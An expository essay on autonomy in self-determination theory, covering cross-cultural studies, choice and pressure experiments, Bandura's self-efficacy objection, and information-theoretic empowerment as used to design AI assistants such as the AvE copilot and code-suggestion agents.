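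In 2018 Shi Yu, Chantal Levesque-Bristol and Yukiko Maeda pooled studies from the United States and East Asia in a meta-analysis. Satisfaction of the need for autonomy had a moderate positive correlation with wellbeing, and the correlation did not differ significantly between the two regions. Together with the survey by Chen's team, this makes it hard to argue that autonomy is irrelevant to wellbeing in East Asia. But the questionnaires in this field often include statements about having choice and freedom, so they do not measure endorsement alone. Nearly all the studies are also correlational.

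### Telling people that they should

Tripathi et al. (2018) got a very different result when they asked 106 American and 106 Indian corporate professionals to judge pairs of environmental posters online, without pay. Participants could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers recorded how long they continued. One set of instructions emphasised personal choice, with phrases such as "if you want" and "you might". Another told participants what they "should" do, and a third avoided both kinds of language.

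Americans worked longer when the instructions emphasised choice, and Indians worked longer when the instructions emphasised obligation. Under the choice instructions, all but one of the Americans continued longer than any Indian. Under the obligation instructions, every Indian continued longer than all but eight of the Americans.

Self-determination theorists recommend the language of choice to support autonomy, and this result counts against recommending it everywhere. The result is weaker evidence against a universal need for autonomy. Participants given the neutral instructions behaved much like those given the choice instructions, so the language of choice itself did little to discourage the Indian participants. Their greater effort seems to have come from the language of obligation. The obligation instructions also told people to examine each poster carefully and pay attention to both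 text and pictures. Some Indian participants may have welcomed this guidance on doing the job well, which would have more to do with competence than with pressure.

In a second study, 62 per cent of 52 Indians recommended the obligation instructions to motivate others, while 85 per cent of 40 Americans recommended the choice instructions. Many of the Indians gave reasons to do with the task, such as the importance of detail. Americans more often complained that the obligation instructions were bossy.

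Tripathi and colleagues consider the reply that Indians may feel autonomous when they meet an obligation. They object that this could make the theory "impervious to disproof", since a theorist could claim after any experiment that the most motivated people must have felt autonomous. The objection is fair if theorists guess at people's motives after seeing the results. They can answer it only by measuring motives separately and accepting the result if Indians who feel pressured by an obligation they do not endorse still thrive.

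The experiment would have been more informative with such a measure. The researchers asked participants whether they felt obliged to do the task as directed, but a person can feel obliged and agree with the obligation. They measured persistence and mood, but not wellbeing over time. Effects this large from a change of wording are rare in psychology, and although the result held in two random halves of the sample, it still needs to be replicated with new participants.

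### Students, translations and the idea of endorsement

Much of the evidence for the theory comes from students, who are often younger, wealthier and more familiar with Western ideas than most people in their countries. Students in Seoul and New York may give similar answers because they live fairly similar lives. Markus and Kitayama themselves suggest that the independent view of the self may best describe White, middle-class American men. *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom* (Stephens, Fryberg and Markus, 2010) reports an experiment in which working-class Americans were more likely than middle-class ones to accept a gift from the experimenter instead of choosing one themselves. So even within one country, students are a poor guide to how much people care about choosing.

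Some studies have sampled people other than students. In a 2001 comparison that Chirkov describes, supervisors' autonomy support predicted satisfaction of the three needs among office workers in Bulgarian state companies and private American ones, and need satisfaction predicted wellbeing. Frank Martela and colleagues reported in 2023 that need satisfaction was also associated with wellbeing in large general-population samples from 27 European countries. These findings make it less likely that the theory applies only to students, but they provide little evidence about East Asia, where critics expect the largest differences.

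Translation is another possible source of error. For their Russian study, Chirkov and Ryan had one person translate the questionnaires into Russian and another translate them back into English, and independent judges compared the two English versions. They then tested whether each part of a questionnaire was as closely related to the quality it was meant to measure in Russian as in English. In a stricter test, they checked whether Russians and Americans with the same level of that quality would give the same average answer. A questionnaire must pass the stricter test before researchers can compare averages, such as those in the table of cultural practices, but they can compare correlations without it.

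Even a questionnaire that passes both tests may not measure endorsement. An identified reason such as "because it is important to me" could mean that a person has made a value her own, or that she recognises a duty she would rather not have. If students' answers were ambiguous in the same way in both countries, the statistics would not reveal the problem.

The most basic objection is that endorsement may itself be a Western idea. Markus (2016) argues that middle-class North Americans in particular expect good motivation to come from a person's own preferences and values. Chirkov replies that people everywhere distinguish between actions that come from themselves and actions that outside forces impose on them, and he cites anthropological research on human universals. However, people could all recognise this distinction without benefiting equally from acting on their own motives.

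Experiments on choice also show why people can give their own preferences less weight and still endorse their choices. In *Let your preference be your guide*, Savani, Markus and Conner (2008) asked whether people everywhere base their choices on their preferences. Tripathi and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that Indians also take other considerations into account. A woman may buy the sari her mother-in-law likes, against her own taste, and still endorse her reason for doing so.

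The objection is stronger against integrated motivation. Markus and Kitayama describe an interdependent self as changing with the social situation, so people with such a self may not expect all their values to fit together. Hernandez and Iyengar describe an experiment in which participants chose between two equally attractive CDs. Afterwards, North Americans liked the chosen CD more and the rejected one less, as people do when they want their preferences to match their actions. Japanese participants showed no comparable change.

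Consistency across relationships may also matter less for wellbeing in some cultures. In 2002 Eunkook Suh reported that people who described themselves similarly across relationships tended to have higher wellbeing, but that the link was weaker in South Korea than in the United States. Someone who is deferential with her parents and blunt with her friends may be untroubled by the difference and endorse how she behaves in each relationship. Integration across a whole life may therefore be a more culturally specific ideal than acting willingly rather than under pressure, which is what most of the cross-cultural questionnaires measure.

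## Control over outcomes, competence and choice

People who choose for themselves gain some control over outcomes, even if only over which puzzle they have to solve. The Asian American children who did best on anagrams they thought their mothers had picked had none of that control, but they may still have endorsed what they were doing. Whether a person can bring about a result is therefore a separate question from whether the action is her own.

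### Effective but under pressure

Before self-determination theory, psychologists who studied motivation mostly asked the first question. As Deci and Ryan describe this work, people act intentionally when they believe that the result depends on what they do and that they are capable of doing it. A pupil is likely to stop trying if she thinks her teacher gives out grades at random, or if she thinks that studying works but that she could never concentrate for long enough.

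However, an action can be intentional without being autonomous. Deci and Ryan give the example of a person with anorexia who refuses food. Her refusal is intentional and may be effective, but she experiences it as a compulsion. They make the same point about someone desperate for approval, who may know exactly how to win it and succeed every time without ever feeling that he could do otherwise.

A person can also act autonomously with very little control over the outcome. If a woman wholeheartedly wants to sit with her dying father through his last week, her action is fully her own, even though she cannot prevent his death, the outcome that matters most to her.

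Control over outcomes can create pressure. Suppose only one surgeon in a district can perform a certain operation. She has more control than her colleagues over whether these patients live, so she may feel unable to take a holiday.

### Why competence is not enough

Of the three needs, competence comes closest to control over outcomes, but it depends on using and extending one's skills, so a person can have one without the other. An heir whose staff carry out his every instruction has a lot of control over outcomes but may never use a skill. A chess player who loses to a grandmaster after the best game of her life didn't get the outcome she wanted, but she may feel very competent, and she has satisfied the need better than the heir.

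The theorists say that competence is not enough for intrinsic motivation, mainly because experiments have found that praise increases it only when people also feel self-determined. In an experiment that Ryan published in 1982, students solved hidden-picture puzzles and were told that they were doing well. Some were also told that they were doing as they "should", and these students later spent less of a free period on the puzzles than those who heard plain praise. Both groups were praised for their ability, so the difference seems to come from the pressure in the wording.

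Competence without autonomy also limits internalisation, according to Vansteenkiste and colleagues. Someone who is good at a dull activity, and close to the person who encourages it, has begun to internalise it, but without autonomy he will probably do it to please others or to avoid guilt. A boy might become good at the piano and still practise mainly because he can't bear to disappoint a grandmother he loves. Self-determination theorists would expect him to be more likely to give it up once she is no longer there to listen.

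If competence can't replace autonomy, gaining more control over outcomes may not help people who lack autonomy, even if they seek power to make up for it. A manager who feels trapped in a career his parents wanted for him might gain more control with each promotion without feeling any freer.

### Studies that measured both

In 1993, Brian Patrick, Ellen Skinner and James Connell tested whether control over outcomes and autonomy are distinct by checking whether measuring both in schoolchildren gave more information than measuring only one. They measured "perceived control" through children's beliefs about what it takes to do well at school and whether they had it, and autonomy through their reasons for doing schoolwork.

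Perceived control and autonomy each predicted how actively the children took part in schoolwork and how they felt about it, even when the researchers held the other constant. Within perceived control, children's belief in their own competence was especially important. So two children who are equally confident of doing well can still feel differently at school, depending on why they do the work. But the study was correlational, so the influence may also run the other way, with children who enjoy school for some other reason becoming more confident and finding better reasons for working.

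In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues asked students to describe the most satisfying event of a recent period and rate how strongly they had felt each of ten things during it. These candidates for basic needs included security, money, physical health and self-esteem, as well as the theory's three needs. Autonomy, competence and relatedness were consistently among the top four, in how strongly students had felt them and in how closely they were related to students' emotions during the event. Self-esteem was the other strong candidate. The pattern was similar for American and South Korean students and for periods of different lengths.

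One of the weaker candidates was popularity or influence, which covered having an impact on what other people think and do. Influence over others is a kind of control over outcomes, but it ranked well below competence. People's best moments seem to involve doing something difficult well more than affecting others. But the students were recalling events they had already chosen as satisfying, and their descriptions may reflect what they think ought to make people happy.

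Diary studies avoid some of this problem. In one that Harry Reis, Sheldon and others published in 2000, 76 students rated every evening for two weeks how capable they had felt in the day's main activities and gave their reasons for doing them. Students tended to feel better on days when they felt more competent than usual and on days when their reasons were more autonomous than usual. Competence and autonomy were each linked to feeling better, even when the other was taken into account. Because the researchers compared each student with herself, a generally cheerful or confident personality can't explain the result, although a good mood on a particular day still could.

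### Having options

In their 1987 article, Deci and Ryan use "choice" to mean action that the whole self endorses, and they explicitly set aside the usual meaning, a decision among options. Most experiments on "choice" are about options, so their results bear on autonomy only indirectly.

In one of the earliest such studies, from 1978, Miron Zuckerman, Deci and others let students pick three of six puzzles and divide 30 minutes among them as they liked. Each student in a comparison group was given the same puzzles and times as one of the students who had chosen. Afterwards, students who had chosen spent more of a free period on the puzzles than those who had not.

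Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Robinson pooled 41 studies of this kind in a 2008 meta-analysis. Having a choice increased intrinsic motivation by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, a fairly small effect. It also increased effort, performance and perceived competence.

Choice helped most when it was irrelevant to the learning task, such as a choice of pen colour. If choice worked by giving people control over outcomes, important choices should have helped most. Trivial choices may work because people can make them with little effort or fear of getting them wrong, and because offering them shows respect. The effect was also larger when researchers compared choice with the most controlling alternatives, so part of the apparent benefit of choice is probably the harm of being under pressure. Two to four choices in a row worked better than one or many. A reward given after the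 choice weakened the effect.

In 2003, Johnmarshall Reeve, Glen Nix and Diane Hamm examined three experiences that might make people feel self-determined: feeling that the action starts from oneself, feeling free of pressure, and feeling that one has a choice. The first two were closely related and helped to explain intrinsic motivation, but the sense of having a choice added little. Reeve and colleagues then found that people became more intrinsically motivated when they could continually decide how to go about the activity, such as what to do next and how fast to work, but not when they picked from a list of options the experimenter provided.

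This supports the theorists' claim that having options is different from autonomy, but it does not show that autonomy is only endorsement. Someone who keeps deciding how to do a task has more independence and control over how it goes than someone who follows instructions. A person who endorses her reasons for doing a job may still dislike being told how to do every step.

### Choosing what someone else wants

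Experimenters can also give two people the same options and put only one of them under pressure. *Choice and Ego-Depletion* (Moller, Deci and Ryan, 2006) reports experiments that did this in response to a 1998 experiment by Roy Baumeister and colleagues. Baumeister's team held that every act of self-control or choice uses up some of a limited supply of mental energy, an effect they called ego depletion. In their experiment, students who had a "high choice" about which side of a debate to argue gave up sooner on a puzzle afterwards. But the experimenter had also told these students that picking a particular side would greatly help the study, and they all picked it.

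Moller and colleagues thought the pressure had tired the students, not the choice. In their first experiment, some students freely chose whether to argue for or against teaching psychology in high schools. The researchers told a second group that the decision was up to them, but also which side it would be helpful to choose. They gave a third group no choice, and said they already had enough people for the other side. Each student in these two groups prepared for the same side as the free-choosing student before them. All the students then worked on a puzzle, not knowing it had no solution, and the researchers timed how long they continued.

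The second and third experiments used other choices, such as whether to watch a film or listen to music, and left out the group with no choice. The table shows how many minutes the students persisted on average.

| Experiment | Students | Task | Free choice | Pressured choice | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Tracing an unsolvable figure | 24.0 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| 2 | 25 | Finding differences with one hand raised | 9.1 | 5.3 | – |
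| 3 | 30 | Crossing out the letter "e" by complicated rules | 14.6 | 11.4 | – |

The students with a pressured choice formally had the same options as those who chose freely, but they gave up sooner in all three experiments. In the first experiment, students who chose freely did not persist significantly longer than students with no choice. A pressured choice therefore seems to reduce persistence compared with a free choice, and perhaps also compared with no choice.

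Each group had only 12 to 15 students. Going by the reported tests, free and pressured choice differed by about one standard deviation in every experiment, which is surprisingly large for such a mild request. The article labels some much smaller figures as standard deviations, but they match the tests only if they are standard errors. In the third experiment, three students resisted the pressure and chose something else. Moller and colleagues replaced them with three students who complied, so the pressured group contained only people who give in to such requests, while the free group could also include people who would have resisted.

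Later studies have cast doubt on ego depletion itself. In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger tested it in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants and found an effect close to zero. Another large project, led by Kathleen Vohs and published in 2021, also found very little effect. Neither project involved choosing under pressure, so they do not directly contradict Moller and colleagues' results. They do undermine the explanation that a pressured choice drains a supply of energy and a free choice does not. They also give a reason to doubt the results themselves, because many of the original findings on depletion came from similarly small samples and similar tasks.

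Even if the students under pressure did give up sooner, a simpler explanation would be that they felt manipulated and saw no reason to work hard for the experimenter. That explanation would still depend on whether students endorsed what they were doing, but not on their energy. Moller and colleagues found that in the third experiment, students' ratings of how self-determined they had felt statistically explained part of the effect. But those ratings included the sense of having a choice, which Reeve and colleagues had found to be a poor indicator of self-determination.

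### One option, taken wholeheartedly

Having options does not guarantee autonomy, but this leaves open whether people can be autonomous without any. John Locke described a clear case of a man without options in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone carries the man, asleep, into a room with a friend he has longed to see, and locks the door. The man wakes up, is delighted to find his friend there, and stays to talk. He does not want to leave, though he could not if he tried.

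Locke concluded that the man stays voluntarily but is not free, because he cannot leave. The man has no control over whether he stays, and an engineer measuring that control in bits would get zero. Yet he fully endorses his motive for staying, so self-determination theorists would have to call him autonomous. In *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy*, Ryan and Deci accept that someone with a single option can feel autonomous if she truly endorses it. They add that someone with many options may feel no autonomy, only resentment at having to decide.

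The verdict is less certain once the man discovers that the door is locked. Deci and Ryan argued in 1987 that circumstances affect people's motivation, including whether they feel pressured, through the meaning people give them. They called this meaning "functional significance". If the lock has jammed by accident, the man may laugh and carry on talking. If his host locked it to make sure he would stay, he may start to feel like a prisoner, even though he has the same single option and the same friend to talk to.

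His contentment could also be a case of sour grapes. Perhaps he tried the door, found it locked, and only then decided that he had wanted to stay. One way to tell would be to ask what he would do if the door opened. If he would still stay, his preference doesn't depend on the lock, but if he would leave at once, he has probably adapted to it. The usual questionnaires about motives don't include this question, because they cover people's reasons for what they are doing now.

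The locked door matters even if he would stay anyway, because he may want to leave in three hours, when he is hungry or the conversation has turned into a quarrel. His autonomy now depends on his still wanting to stay, and only an open door would protect it if he changed his mind. Options therefore have a value that a measure of present endorsement can't capture. Self-determination theorists can agree with this, since they distinguish having options from autonomy without claiming that options are worthless.

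Ordinary cases usually restrict choice less than Locke's does. If a small school teaches German as its only foreign language, a student can often still decline to study a language at all. A girl who dreams of living in Berlin may take German as gladly as if she had picked it from ten languages. The students given no choice in Moller and colleagues' first experiment were in a similar position, and they persisted nearly as long as those who chose freely. They had heard a reason for the restriction, which may have helped, but nobody measured whether they endorsed the side they were given.

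### Bandura's objection

Albert Bandura, who introduced the idea of self-efficacy in 1977, did not think psychologists needed a separate concept of autonomy. Self-efficacy is people's belief that they can do what a situation requires, and Bandura considered it the most important part of human agency. He took "autonomous" to mean acting entirely independently of one's surroundings, and pointed out that nobody acts that way. His objection does not apply to self-determination theory, in which people can act autonomously under many kinds of influence.

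A more serious objection is that self-efficacy produces the effects that the theorists credit to autonomy. Teachers who listen to pupils and avoid pressuring them probably also give them useful feedback and tasks they can manage. Their pupils come to believe that they can succeed, and on Bandura's view this belief is enough to make them happier and more persistent. The finding that choice increases perceived competence fits this explanation well.

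The two theories make different predictions about some people. The law student who studies out of guilt nearly always gets the grades she aims for, so she has good reason to believe in her abilities. If self-efficacy were what mattered, she should be doing well, but self-determination theorists expect her to be anxious even when her grades are good. Bandura could explain her distress, because he also held that people become depressed when they judge themselves by standards they cannot meet, and her real standard may be never to rest. That explanation is quite close to introjected motivation, because it attributes her distress to how she treats herself rather than to doubts about her work.

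Self-determination theorists can also reply with studies that hold competence constant. Autonomy still predicted how the schoolchildren felt in 1993, how the students felt from day to day in the diary study, and how satisfied the Dutch nursing-home residents were with their lives. In 2016, Anja Van den Broeck and colleagues found in a meta-analysis of 99 workplace studies that the three needs generally contributed separately to wellbeing.

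This reply is weaker than it looks, because people who report a lot of autonomy tend to report a lot of competence too. When two questionnaires correlate strongly, holding one constant doesn't fully remove its influence. With two predictors, the standardised coefficient for autonomy is

Coefficient = (*r*<sub>AW</sub> − *r*<sub>CW</sub> × *r*<sub>AC</sub>) ÷ (1 − *r*<sub>AC</sub>²)

where *r*<sub>AW</sub> is the correlation of autonomy with wellbeing, *r*<sub>CW</sub> that of competence with wellbeing, and *r*<sub>AC</sub> that of autonomy with competence.

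Suppose Bandura is right and autonomy has no effect on wellbeing. Competence correlates with wellbeing at 0.60, and autonomy correlates with competence at 0.80. Autonomy will then correlate with wellbeing at 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, only because autonomous people tend to be more competent. If the questionnaires had no measurement error, the regression coefficient for autonomy would correctly be (0.48 − 0.60 × 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 0.

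Real questionnaires contain error. If the autonomy and competence questionnaires each have a reliability of 0.80, which is typical, the three correlations shrink to about 0.43, 0.54 and 0.64. The coefficient for autonomy becomes about 0.15 and that for competence about 0.44. A researcher would conclude that autonomy makes a small separate contribution, although in this example it makes none. Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni showed in 2016 that this mistake is easy to make throughout psychology, and that large samples make it more likely, because a false coefficient of this size is more often statistically significant in them.

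Meta-analyses don't solve the problem, because pooling studies that share a weakness makes the average more precise without removing the weakness. This includes recent ones, such as the 2024 meta-analysis in which Gavin Slemp and colleagues linked support for the three needs to motivation and wellbeing. People who support one need usually support the others, so it is hard to tell which kind of support makes the difference.

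The same error can also undermine Bandura's argument. If autonomy produced the whole effect and competence none of it, a similar calculation would give competence a false coefficient. The correlations therefore can't show that self-efficacy explains the effects of autonomy either. Small separate coefficients, of 0.1 or 0.2, are poor evidence for either theory unless the researchers have corrected for measurement error.

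Experiments that vary pressure while keeping feedback about ability the same are more convincing. In Ryan's 1982 experiment, for example, every student heard that they were doing well. A follower of Bandura could still reply that adding "as you should" makes the praise fainter. A student who hears it may think she has only done what was expected, and so gain less confidence than a student who hears only that she did well.

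## Empowerment as an information-theoretic measure of control

Psychologists usually measure control over outcomes by asking people whether they think their actions bring results. In a simple enough setting, researchers can calculate it instead. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a way to do this in two 2005 papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Their measure, empowerment, is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into what happens later, where an agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a robot. The calculation does not include confidence or rights, which the word "empowerment" also suggests in ordinary speech.

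### Mutual information and channel capacity

The measure comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948 to study the transmission of messages. Its basic quantity, entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. Someone waiting for the result of a fair coin toss faces 1 bit of uncertainty, because there are two equally likely results. Four equally likely results make 2 bits, and eight make 3. If a biased coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" will usually be right. In general,

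*H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*s*)

where *S* is the unknown result, *p*(*s*) is the probability of a particular result *s*, and Σ means adding up the terms for all possible results.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *A* is an action and *S* is the state that follows it, then

*I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

The last term is the average uncertainty about the state that remains after learning the action. Suppose a lamp's switch is on half the time, and the lamp always follows the switch. Knowing the switch's position then removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If someone cuts the wire, the lamp stays off in either switch position, so the mutual information is zero.

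Mutual information depends on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. If nobody ever touches the switch, the mutual information is zero even with perfect wiring, because the state of the lamp is never in doubt. Shannon separated use from wiring by defining the capacity of a channel, such as a telegraph line, as the most information it could carry if the sender used it in the best possible way. Capacity depends only on how likely each received signal is, given each signal the sender might choose.

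### Four doors and a faulty switch

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's surroundings as a channel. The agent sends actions into it and receives whatever its senses register afterwards. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

*E* = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions over the next *n* steps, and *S* is the state the agent perceives at the end of them. The agent picks sequence *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and "max" means the highest mutual information that any set of these probabilities can produce. The surroundings determine *p*(*s* | *a*), the probability of ending in state *s* after sequence *a*, which stays fixed.

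Suppose a woman is in a room with four doors, which all open reliably and lead to different places. Her choice of door determines where she ends up, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero. Uncertainty about where she will be is greatest if she picks each door equally often, so her empowerment over one step is log<sub>2</sub> 4, or 2 bits. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. If two of the doors led to the same corridor, she could reach only three places, and her empowerment would fall to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits.

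Unreliable results also reduce empowerment. Suppose a lamp's switch has two positions, on and off, but 10 per cent of the time the lamp does the opposite of what the switch is set to. Someone who knows the switch's position is still uncertain about the lamp by −0.1 log<sub>2</sub> 0.1 − 0.9 log<sub>2</sub> 0.9, or 0.47 bits. The total uncertainty about the lamp is at most 1 bit, when the switch is in each position half the time. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

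A failure rate of 10 per cent removes nearly half the control because nobody looking at the lamp can tell whether its state reflects a choice or a failure. If the lamp flickered whenever the switch failed, failures would be recognisable and empowerment would be 0.9 bits. A switch that always did the opposite would give a full bit of empowerment, because anyone who knew about the fault could still set the lamp as she liked.

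The original definition counts only results that the agent perceives. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves one square at a time on an endless grid. In five moves it can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 61, or 5.93 bits. Near a box that it can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can also influence where the box ends up. If it can't perceive the box, its empowerment stays at 5.93 bits. Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead researchers look, so a person does not have a single level of it even in one place. Later work on AI assistants mostly uses states of the world instead of perceptions.

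### What an agent could do

The probabilities that give the maximum serve only to score a state and do not describe what anyone does there. The woman with four doors has an empowerment of 2 bits because she could use each door equally often, but she may actually use the front door 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The mutual information between her actual choices and where she ends up would then be 1.36 bits, and it would be zero if she always used the front door. Her empowerment is 2 bits in all these cases because it measures her potential influence.

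In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the measure, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) compare this to owning a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one, even if they have no bottle to open at the moment. Similarly, an agent that seeks empowerment moves towards states with many options but need not try them all. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that such a drive could help animals survive, because an individual cannot learn from its own death. They summarised it as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". The qualification matters because, as Salge and colleagues point out, an agent that only maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal that leaves it with few options.

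*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) also connects empowerment to psychology by quoting Ryan and Deci's definition of intrinsic motivation. But in AI research, "intrinsic" usually means that an agent calculates its own reward instead of receiving one for a particular task, whether or not the agent finds anything interesting.

The same article cites a study in which people performing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when their empowerment was high. In the terms of self-determination theory, this looks like frustration of the need for competence. People trying to steer something will be annoyed if it doesn't respond, whatever their reason for steering it.

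### Helping without guessing the goal

An AI assistant seldom knows exactly what a person wants. One common solution is goal inference, in which the assistant watches what she does and estimates which goal best explains it. This can fail if she makes mistakes, or if the assistant does not consider her real goal. Empowerment appeals to designers because it does not require guessing her goal. An assistant that increases the number of states she can reach will often make the one she wants easier to reach too.

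*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal gets it wrong and opens door B. A robot that increases her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves door A shut because she can't fit through it, and door D because it leads to the same place as C.

"AvE" stands for "Assistance via Empowerment". The assistant uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Here the reward combines general aims, such as avoiding collisions, with an estimate of the person's empowerment. Du and colleagues present this as a way to help people without limiting their autonomy. As far as they know, they were the first to use the idea successfully to assist real people.

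They began with a simulated person on a grid who heads straight for a goal but starts trapped by heavy blocks, either in a corner or in the centre. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. The researchers compared empowerment with goal inference in 100 trials, each with a randomly placed goal. A trial failed if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The average number of steps in the table excludes failed trials.

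| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals including the real one | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two possible goals without the real one | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.80 |
| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.10 | 100% | 1.91 |

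Empowerment and goal inference with a short, correct list of goals both succeeded every time, but empowerment was slower. From the centre, the person needed only about half as many steps with goal inference. Du and colleagues conclude that goal inference is better when the assistant can identify the goal accurately.

In the failed trials, the assistant using goal inference had put a block on the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, and the two were stuck because the assistant had no further movements to learn from. A more sophisticated assistant might take the waiting as strong evidence that the goal was under the block, so part of empowerment's advantage comes from a weakness in this version of goal inference. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since an assistant that switched to empowerment at this point would move the block away.

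### Twenty people and a lunar lander

Du and colleagues then tested the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A program acting as copilot could change the player's commands. The program was not given the flags' location, but it received a reward during training when the lander reached them. Each person played half their rounds with a copilot that also received a bonus for empowerment and half with one that did not.

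True empowerment would have taken too long to calculate during a game, so the researchers used a proxy. From each position, the program simulated ten random flights and calculated the variance of their final positions. The researchers adapted this from the sampling method of Salge and colleagues, who counted the different states that a sample of simulated action sequences reached.

Variance can rank situations differently from empowerment. Someone who can reliably reach positions 0 and 10 on a line has two options, or 1 bit of empowerment, and the positions have a variance of 25. Someone who can reliably reach every whole number from 1 to 8 has 3 bits of empowerment, but the variance is only 5.25. Random disturbances also increase the variance without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is inaccurate and that it relies on such disturbances being weak and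 similar everywhere.

Players landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17 per cent with the other, a highly significant difference. The researchers varied the order of the two copilots so that practice would not favour either. Players' comments suggested that the empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the lander but reduced their control over the side thrusters. They landed where they wanted more often, even though they had less control over individual movements.

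The empowerment bonus rewarded positions from which the lander could go to many places. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, as one would expect, since a lander that has touched down has nowhere left to go. The bonus also didn't distinguish the player's control from the copilot's, because both steered the same craft.

After the game, players answered a group of survey questions labelled "autonomy", about whether they had sufficient control over the lander, whether the copilot often overrode useful commands, and whether it helped too much or too little. On average, they rated their control higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 against 3.6 out of 7), but none of the differences in this group remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The questions were mostly about control over outcomes, so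 a player could have felt in full control of the lander while playing only to avoid letting the experimenter down.

### From potential to exercised influence

The sampling method becomes impractical when there are too many possible futures to simulate. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) therefore developed a version they call effective empowerment. It drops the maximum and uses the mutual information produced by what the person and the assistant actually do:

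Effective empowerment = average of Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> *I*(*A*<sub>*t*</sub>; *S*<sup>+</sup> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>)

At each time *t*, *A*<sub>*t*</sub> is the person's action, *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the current state, and *S*<sup>+</sup> is the state at a randomly chosen later time. The number *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the distant future counts. If *γ* is 0.9, that later time is about ten steps ahead on average. The sum runs over all future times, so an assistant can increase it by helping the person reach states in which her actions will have more influence.

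This changes the measure to reflect the influence people actually exercise. At a single step, the woman who uses the front door 70 per cent of the time scores 1.36 bits instead of 2. If she always uses the front door, she scores zero, and an assistant gets no credit for unlocking the other three doors. But if the data come from four people who each always use a different door, the mutual information is 2 bits again. The result therefore depends on whose behaviour the researchers include.

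To estimate effective empowerment, Myers and colleagues train neural networks to recognise which states really came later, both with and without the person's current action as an input. The more the action improves the prediction, the more information it carries about the future. The difference between the two predictions is used as the assistant's reward.

They also proved a connection between effective empowerment and how well people achieve their goals:

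√(effective empowerment) ≤ (*β* ÷ *e*) × *J*

Here *J* is the reward the person obtains, averaged over the goals she might have, *β* measures how consistently she chooses better actions over worse ones, and *e* is approximately 2.718. Increasing effective empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for *J*. For example, quadrupling effective empowerment doubles this minimum.

The proof assumes that every way of distributing reward over the possible states is equally likely, that people can eventually reach any state, and that the calculation extends far enough into the future. Real goals are not distributed so evenly. A higher minimum also doesn't ensure that the actual average rises, and it guarantees nothing about any one person's goal.

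In simulations on a grid, the new method did about as well as the older one when there were two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. In one kitchen, their assistant helped the team score 91.3, compared with 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the person's rewards and 5.1 for the older empowerment method. However, a random assistant scored 69.3, so the two competing methods were easy to beat. A program trained to imitate people stood in for the human player.

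*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses effective empowerment to evaluate AI agents rather than to train them to assist people. In text games, web browsing and the use of software tools, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to perform better. This supports the idea that the measure tracks a general ability to get things done, which it can do without any information about why an agent acts or whether it endorses anything.

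### Stopping a code suggestion at a decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. These assistants use large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A suggestion may start well and then go wrong because the assistant has wrongly inferred what the programmer intends, and she then has to fix it. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop before the programmer has a decision to make.

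They train it on finished programs. The algorithm cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how likely the rest of the text is, one token after another. It keeps the longest continuation for which

−log<sub>2</sub> *p*(continuation) < *η*

where *p*(continuation) is the probability of all the tokens so far taken together, and *η* is a threshold that the researchers choose. The assistant then learns to produce this continuation and nothing after it.

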